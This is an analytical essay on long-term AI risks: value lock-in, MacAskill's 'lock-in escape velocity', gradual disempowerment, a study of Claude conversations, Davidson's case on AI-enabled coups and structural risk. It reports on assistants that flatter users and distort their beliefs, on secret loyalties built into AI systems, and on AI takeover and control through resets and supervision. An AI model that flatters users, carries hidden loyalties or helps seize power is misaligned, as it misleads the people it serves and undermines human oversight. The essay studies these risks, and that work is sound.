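The authors consider their arguments about storing information and fending off disruption solid. They are less certain of those about alignment and drift, since they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by standing still. Lasting for trillions of years would mean moving to other stars and perhaps meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

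### From possible to likely

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* builds on this paper and considers how likely such lasting effects are. In MacAskill's scenario, the dominant power writes a constitution and gives an AGI the goal of enforcing it. The police and military AI systems obey the constitution, and a fresh copy of the original AGI regularly checks those that have been learning as they work. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

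A single country could do this within its own borders without ruling the world. Two countries could do it by treaty, provided each could verify that all the other's police and military systems would uphold it. Such a treaty would solve the problem Amodei described at Davos, that neither side could trust the other to hold back, and would serve the same purpose as the fine in the prisoner's dilemma. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems with goals chosen by both sides could enforce a compromise that neither side could otherwise promise to keep. The same invention could therefore solve coordination failures and make value lock-in easier, which is a reason to be wary of treating the two as one problem with one solution.

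People could also design their successors. Until now, each generation has differed from its parents, and some moral progress may have depended on that. Most minds created after AGI will probably be artificial, and MacAskill expects their makers to choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need secret police if the population had been designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, well-meaning parents could entrench the moral views of their time just as firmly if they all passed them on.

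Living people might fix their own values as well. A religious believer could choose to become unable to doubt, or a party loyalist could make their loyalty permanent. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead ordinary people to do this, to prove they would never hold some shameful opinion. The effect on the long-term future would be greatest if the same people also stopped ageing and kept their power.

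MacAskill's most important addition is the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years, and in that time it could develop the means to hold on for another 20, and then for another 40. If it keeps extending its rule this way, it never needs a technology that guarantees a million years in power.

This would greatly improve a regime's chance of lasting. A regime with a constant 1 per cent risk of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. But if each success doubles the length of the next term, as in MacAskill's example, 17 successes in a row take the regime past a million years. A 90 per cent chance of success at each step gives it a 17 per cent chance of getting that far, and a 99 per cent chance at each step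 gives it an 84 per cent chance.

A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that contains the essay, gives the general condition. If *h*(*t*) is the yearly risk at time *t* that society leaves its current state, the chance that it is still there at time *T* is exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*). For that chance not to approach zero as *T* grows, total future risk must be finite, so *h*(*t*) must fall faster than 1/*t*. A regime that always has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next doubling of *t* does not meet this condition and will eventually fall, though perhaps not for a very long time.

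MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even chances today. The variance would fall by a third if an informed observer in 2100 could put the chance of an excellent future at either 79 per cent or 21 per cent. It would also fall by a third on average if this century had a one in three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing. The estimate is compatible with both the gradual narrowing in the first case and the all-or-nothing outcome in the second.

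MacAskill expects most of the reduction to come from something other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. He gives no calculation for the figure of a third and says he is not confident the events behind it will happen, but he does give some of his reasons. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77 per cent. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He means a period in which AI drives extremely fast progress, and he thinks it would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. The figure of a third is best read as one well-informed person's judgement.

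### What history shows about succession

Well before either paper, Caplan asked whether tyranny could become permanent. In highlights from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib (2005), he observed that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long, and asked whether this was inherent or an accident. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan concluded that succession was the key to a long life for such regimes. A totalitarian state with free neighbours cannot shut its future leaders off from outside influence without falling dangerously far behind, and that exposure weakens their commitment. The two dangers he named were any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and movement towards world government.

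According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he called this a guess. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a much longer period of millions of years.

Research on dictators seems at first to contradict him. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report on all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43 per cent of regimes lasted a year and 32 per cent lasted five. Even among highly personal dictatorships, which had no strong party or army behind the ruler,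 only 22 per cent collapsed when the leader died. They argue that the people around a dead dictator unite behind a successor to protect their own privileges.

The comparison makes a ruler's death look somewhat less disruptive than it is, because a coup is often an attempt to end the regime, and because rulers who died in office had already lasted 16 years on average, against seven for the others. More importantly, the study counts a regime as intact if the same group stays in power under the same rules. By that standard, the regimes of Stalin and Mao both survived them, because the Communist Party kept power in each country, but these are the two cases in which Caplan saw a large change in policy. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) also distinguishes a change of leader from a change of regime. Studying value lock-in requires distinguishing a change of regime from a change of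 values as well, because a regime can outlive its founder's values.

Estimates of how much ageing matters differ for a similar reason. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, because most lose power for some other reason first. But Frantz said in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) that personalist rulers are most vulnerable in their early years, before they have purged their rivals, and that after 20 years in office, death becomes the main way they leave. An end to ageing would therefore help the most entrenched dictators far more than the average one. Dictators are already getting older without AGI. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed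 at about 55.

Frantz's pattern also gives MacAskill some support, since it shows rulers using a few years of power to make the following years safer. But history does not show that the risk keeps falling. *Cliophysics* found that in many African countries the risk of a change of political system was high at first, then levelled off, and rose again as the system aged and lost legitimacy. *The mortality of companies* cites findings that company lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that an old company is about as likely to fail next year as a young one. MacAskill can reasonably reply that these institutions are made of people, who tire, quarrel and retire, but then the case for escape velocity depends on what AI would change and gets little support from the past.

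Of the four tests, this kind of lock-in fails the one on origin, as the crusade against the Cathars illustrates. It would pass on mechanism, because no earlier ruler had officials whose loyalty could be copied, inspected and reset. It would also pass on size, since a regime lasting a million years would last about 200 times as long as recorded history. It would partly pass on remedies. Constitutional lawyers have long experience of limiting a government's powers, but nobody has much experience of checking what an army of AI systems is loyal to. All three passes depend on the mechanism working, and Robin Hanson doubts that it would.

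### Hanson's objections

Hanson set out his doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He agrees with much of the book but thinks it confuses two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and prevent any deviation, or competition in a stable environment might gradually make the fittest values the most common, with nobody in charge.

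Hanson's first objection to the idea of a takeover is that immortality does not keep values stable. He says that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots". He grants that some people imagine AGIs with values in a separate, protected module, but he thinks there are many good reasons to doubt this.

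Hanson was responding to MacAskill's book, and *AGI and Lock-in*, which came out soon afterwards, has a better reply than the book did. It assumes that individual systems may drift, and relies on resets and supervision to catch them rather than on a protected module. Software also rots largely because the systems around it change. An old program with the same inputs and the same machine will still give the same answers. An institution that stopped the world from changing could therefore keep its software in much the same condition. Hanson's objection has more force against a lasting regime that wants growth and new knowledge, which could not do this. Nobody has run an organisation of AI systems under these controls for even a decade, so the claim that they would catch all serious drift is untested, as is Hanson's assumption that such an organisation would drift for the same reasons as a city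 or a firm.

Hanson next objects that MacAskill's argument requires one power to impose its will everywhere, and that only one scenario in the book, a sudden takeover by a single AI, seems capable of producing this. Hanson calls this scenario "foom" and has long doubted it. He says MacAskill claims that other scenarios would also suffice but doesn't try to show how.

MacAskill's later essay describes several ways lock-in could happen. It could begin in one country, spread by treaty or grow from a short period of rule through escape velocity. It might not need a single winner, because several powers could hold their territory indefinitely if defending it became much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be this easy to defend, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in plain view. But in a footnote in *Better Futures*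 he adds that secure borders would not amount to lock-in by themselves, since ideas could still spread between societies. A reader of his summary asked whether natural selection would resume among several immortal powers with conflicting values, which is close to the second process in Hanson's review.

These replies weaken Hanson's objection without removing it. MacAskill still expects the dominant country to emerge through an intelligence explosion, in which growth becomes so fast that a small lead turns into a decisive one. This could be slower than foom and involve many AI systems, but it still depends on very rapid change. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids relying on rapid change by assuming dominance, which is legitimate in an argument about feasibility but doesn't help estimate how likely lock-in is. Hanson, in turn, has to assume that power will remain spread among competitors while the economy,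 by his own forecast, speeds up more than fiftyfold.

Hanson also points out that any power that ruled Earth would probably meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. This matters little here, because a billion-year tyranny would count as value lock-in under any definition that people in this debate use.

Hanson's last objection, and the hardest to answer, is about remedies. MacAskill's book recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then spends perhaps centuries working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce all this could itself stop values from changing. He expects values to converge eventually under competition, but much faster if a central body regulates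 that competition. Caplan gave a similar warning about using world government to protect against catastrophe, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, says that totalitarians could capture institutions built to monitor dangerous technologies.

MacAskill called this tension the lock-in paradox, since people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. *Better Futures* proposes, among other things, that new arrangements for global governance be explicitly temporary. That would help if the people in charge left when their term ended. But his example of escape velocity begins with a world government that is sure of only ten years in power, and an expiry date would not stop it from using those years to secure the next twenty. For the expiry date to work, someone outside the government would have to be able to make it leave.

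## The view that AI removes the human participation that keeps institutions in check

Even a government that wants to ignore its people has always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this need, even if no ruler plans it and no AI system tries to seize control. They call the slow loss of human influence that would follow gradual disempowerment. It would only require companies to keep buying cheaper labour and governments to keep up with their rivals, whereas the permanent regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe has to defend itself deliberately.

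### Six claims

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
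4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Much of this could describe a world without AI. The paper's example of economic power corrupting both politics and culture is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. The link to AI is the claim that institutions have served people partly because they needed human participation, which AI could replace.

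Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If its government drives a quarter of its workers into exile, it loses 20 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90 per cent of revenue and taxes on wages only 10 per cent, driving out a quarter of the workers loses the government only 2.5 per cent. Its rulers may be no crueller than before, but they have much less financial reason not to drive workers out.

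According to Kulveit and colleagues, earlier machines did not have this effect, because they took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work that still needed doing. A calculator does the sum, but someone has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI may come to do that part too, in nearly every kind of mental work, leaving people little to move on to. But nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of human participation hard to recognise, and it also makes the effect hard to measure.

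### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and Kulveit and colleagues put the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60 per cent. People therefore produce much of what the economy makes and buy most of it. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a customer's cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer can buy it because someone pays for the customer's own work. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them. Strikes would lose their force, and so would boycotts, because most people would have little to spend.

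This outcome can happen even if no company wants it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software, and a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

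In the milder version of this future, people live well on investments or payments from the state, while a growing share of the economy serves AI systems' activities. In the severe version, those activities drive up the price of land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous. The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. The rising wages that Derek Thompson reported in spring 2026 are therefore as consistent with this view as with the view of AI as a normal technology, and wage data may not distinguish the two until late.

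Culture here includes beliefs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and this limited the damage they could do, because a community ruined by its own ideology could not go on spreading it. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep a harmful idea in circulation however much it harmed the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting now produce similar behaviour in unrelated models. Sydney is a weak example of culture escaping human control, though, because it first spread through people who found it fascinating.

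Human culture might also matter less even as it flourishes. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and can reach wider audiences than before, but whose communities remain marginal within modern states.

The argument has the most historical support when it is applied to the state. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues add that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, which is the restraint on presidents that LawAI described. AI could replace taxpayers and soldiers, and it could draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Ministers might stay in office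 while AI systems wrote the advice they received and the rules they signed.

The paper argues that when a healthy state rescues people from a failing economy, it can simply shift the problem to the state. If wages disappear and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies, nobody starves, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. If they ask the government to shield them from manipulative AI content, this gives it power over what they read. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying for rules that increase those profits.

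### Oil states as a partial test

Some governments already live on money that few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what happens when a government needs its people less. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

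Studies disagree on whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from those without it in many other ways, so they followed individual countries over much longer periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested they became less so. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appears after that.

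If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens. A state that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would be in that position. But Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one, so a new source of revenue does not by itself undo institutions that already work.

Norway also shows a limit of the comparison between oil and AI. Norwegians still do their country's work, staff its ministries and serve in its army, and even the least democratic oil states need people as guards. The evidence from oil therefore covers only states that depend less on taxpayers, while the argument about AI concerns states that lose nearly every kind of dependence on people at once, so the effect could be much larger than anything in the data on oil. On the other hand, several Gulf monarchies give their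 citizens free health care and secure jobs but little say in government. This resembles the milder version of gradual disempowerment and does not support the version in which people cannot feed themselves.

Rentier states show that people could lose their hold over a government long before AI, so the problem did not originate with AI. There is a stronger case that its mechanism is specific to AI, because no earlier source of wealth could also replace officials and soldiers.

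### What the labour share shows so far

If AI were already pushing people out of the economy, one would expect workers' share of income to fall, and in the US it has. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, from a peak of about 58 per cent in 1970. This figure and the 60 per cent in *Gradual Disempowerment* measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that workers lost a sixth of their share in under two years.

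The 49.6 per cent covers only people who work for an employer. *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share for 1929 at 49.5 per cent. That is slightly lower than now, although no machine of the time could replace human thought. Many Americans then worked on their own farms or in their own shops, and the national accounts treat such earnings as business income, which lowers the share. The paper's 60 per cent comes from another FRED series, compiled at the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis, which adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their labour.

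The share has still fallen. The Labor Department's measure, which the World Socialist Web Site (2026) describes as covering only the business sector and crediting the self-employed with wages, was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* puts it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. But much of the fall came before today's AI. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reports that a similar measure was already down to 57.7 per cent in early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

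Economists have many other explanations for the fall in labor's share of income, including weaker unions, cheap imports, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compared the latest fall with earlier periods and, according to S&P Global (2026), found the same forces at work within industries. Some of the change comes from how income is counted. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their pay as business profits, and ITIF's *the false panic over workers declining share of income* points out that gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which has grown faster than wages.

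AI may still be helping to lower labor's share of income. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis says in the Hindustan Times article that AI can do some tasks once done by highly paid people, so a computer science graduate might find a job but earn less. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing anyone, because it raises the profits of technology companies that employ few people. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

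Even if AI were the only cause of a fall in workers' share of income, the fall would not show that people were losing control of the economy, because the income workers lose goes largely to other people. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

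### What happens in conversations with AI

Another kind of evidence comes from what people say to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

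The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form a false picture of reality, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to express their own values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation and forgetting how to steer by the stars would not qualify. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one step of a human's.

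Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. The last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development.

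At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would still amount to 76,000 conversations a day. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or only because different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

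Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried these risks, and this result matters more for the argument about institutions. A company that trained its AI simply to please people might therefore make it worse for them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the sort that developers use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite such behaviour, the model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

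The study measures effects on individuals, which are far removed from the fate of an economy or a state. Sharma and colleagues link the two by suggesting that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if their joint work no longer expresses what the people value, important parts of culture could drift while humans still appear to be in charge. Nothing in the conversations tests this. The study does document flattery, verdicts on the people in users' lives, and ready-made scripts for personal messages. People got all of these from friends and advisers long before chatbots, so on this evidence AI amplifies an existing problem.

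### Davidson's objection: power for a few people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose control as a result. He calls the piece rough notes, but it is the most probing reply to the argument.

He begins with money. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, such as data centres. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If wages stay above that cost, governments can tax them.

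Suppose ten people share an income of 100. Labour receives 60, divided equally among the ten, and one of them owns all the capital and receives the other 40. The owner gets 46 and each of the others gets 6. If AI then does all the work and total income stays the same, the owner gets 100 and the others get nothing. Humans still receive all the income, but nine of the ten no longer have a role in the economy. This is power concentration, in which a few people gain control over a society, and Davidson agrees that the argument points strongly towards it.

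Davidson reasons similarly about culture and the state. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still decide what sells, and he expects those who avoid harmful content to do visibly better and others to copy them. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power through competition. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish another for defecting, so cooperation could last. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite a solution to technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

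He therefore considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about those two dangers, but not an important risk in its own right. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad if the AI is well aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Because the process is slow, he thinks much of the work can wait until the problem is clearer and better AI can help.

Davidson thinks it is urgent to work on both takeover by power-seeking AI and AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group uses AI to take power illegitimately. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how such a coup might happen. A head of state could put AI systems that obey only him into the army. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves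 and use them to plan and carry out a coup. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials who will go along with them, and AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same loss of human participation, but in an AI-enabled coup someone exploits it on purpose. Davidson thinks that such a coup would concentrate power more severely than market forces would, and that resistance might come too late.

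Two of the paper's authors replied to Davidson in the comments. One of them, Kulveit, argued that the whole process could happen with aligned AI if "aligned" means that the AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. He thought alignment would rule it out only if the word meant something as demanding as carrying out humanity's considered wishes. Davidson answered that even on the weaker meaning, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so they disagree about more than the definition.

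Kulveit also doubted that owning property would protect people. Property is secure only while a state enforces it, so people who live on investments or benefits depend on the state more than people who can earn. A commenter writing on his behalf added that a worker who loses their savings can start again, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer to Davidson's question about why the state would matter more than it does today.

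Holding an office may not protect anyone either. Kulveit pointed out that the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another reader objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and that later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history looks more like a series of violent takeovers than gradual disempowerment.

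Kulveit's most useful question was whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. If they serve the state as an institution, they may do its work while the humans in office merely approve it. Davidson asked why the office-holders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Neither settled the point, which determines whether the last few powerful people keep their power or lose it too.

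The other author put more weight on competition. A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards, and every leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest to do the same. Safe AI might also exist but be so much less capable than unsafe AI that rivals would not use it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the people at the top can cooperate, which Davidson expects to be fairly easy. Hassabis and Amodei are among the few dozen people he has in mind. At Davos, both wanted a slower pace, but neither offered to slow down first. The delays later that year give his optimism some support.

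Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling assistants that flatter their users and play down distant dangers. In this scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use AI systems that divert most of what they produce to worthless ends. He found this more convincing than he had expected, and he accepts that AI which is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power would make it a distinct threat. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because millions of capable AI systems could work on fixing the misalignment as the scenario unfolded.

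Davidson's objection is strong on economics. People who earn no wages can still have influence while they own the machines. But the objection changes the classification less than it seems to. Davidson grants that markets could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it, and that this would happen because AI had made most people's work unnecessary. Rule by a few would be an old outcome, but AI would have added a new route to it. The objection makes more difference to the choice of remedies. Inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties might stop a coup, but it would not help people who owned no capital. Davidson suggests giving everyone some money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. Any government that can tax and pass laws could attempt that without much specialised knowledge of AI.

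### Jedlička's objection: people fight back

Neither side in that exchange says much about the nine people who lose their incomes. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, centres his criticism on this omission in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, and that they are full of feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

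Jedlička has plenty of historical examples to draw on. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He imagines a bloc of companies and employees who depend on AI facing a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or independence because of it. How people interpret events would matter as much as the events themselves, because the public would be just as angry if it wrongly blamed AI for layoffs caused by bad management.

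The figures on pay show signs of such feedback. The Hindustan Times article links voters' frustration over rising costs to the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections. It also quotes an investment strategist who expects politics to limit how far workers' share of income can fall.

But machine-breaking had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A studio that could make films without writers could wait out a strike indefinitely. In his examples, people could still withhold something that others needed, whereas the argument he criticises is about what happens when they no longer can. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, and expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress it. The two positions are compatible if resistance comes early, while people still have leverage. Jedlička allows that events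 could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

He also objects to the claim that disempowerment would be global, because AI enters societies that differ greatly. The European Union has strong labour protections, which may soften the loss of jobs. China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. The US has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička expects these systems to take different paths, much as countries once built railways to different gauges. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that states compete, so one that keeps people in their jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. That pressure will probably vary by sector, since a country might lose a war by keeping human pilots but not by keeping human judges.

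Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. The training delays of autumn 2026 show fears about AI changing its development, but on a far smaller scale than the upheaval he has in mind. He doesn't estimate how likely such an upheaval is, and he says its timing and character are hard to predict. His paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but much less reason to expect that people would prevent it.

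If he is right, knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict whether people will lose their influence. The outcome would also depend on unions, courts and elections, so the same AI systems could leave people powerless in one country but not in another. That weakens the case for treating the problem as only an AI risk, even if AI supplies the new mechanism.

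## The view that the risk lies in the interaction between AI and society

If the effects of AI can differ so much between countries, neither the AI nor the country can be the whole cause. Some researchers think this is usually true. They consider "AI risk or general problem?" a false choice, because the danger comes from the combination of AI's effects on a society and the way people there use it.

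Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the vocabulary for this position in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, such as faking a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to also consider the incentives and pressures that make such steps likely, and they called this a structural perspective.

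Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of how the First World War began, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like, although historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

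This view rests on a claim that Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for: in many situations, the risk would stay much the same if one person acted differently. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

### Influence in both directions

AI can change the setting in which people make decisions. A nuclear power deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. If AI helped a rival track that country's submarines and missiles, its government might escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might not involve any AI, but AI would still have made it more likely.

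The social setting can also change how people build and use AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Uber as a company that suffered for its lax safety culture, but it suffered only after someone had died.

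Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone gave the two directions plainer names in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). The Uber crash falls under "AI risks with structural causes", as does the risk from companies that cut corners on safety to win a race. The nuclear case falls under "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", because the direct cause of the harm need not involve AI. A police state that AI makes cheaper to run also belongs here.

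Clarke and Whittlestone also warn against treating structural risks as a separate category. They see structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how important incentives are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) put more weight on the setting. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end whoever carries out its steps. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind may be the easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant.

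Critch tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. In one, companies automate their management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered, and eventually the companies use up the farmland and water that people need to live. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand better reports, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Humanity dies out in all three. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues later wrote about the economy in their account of gradual disempowerment is already in this story.

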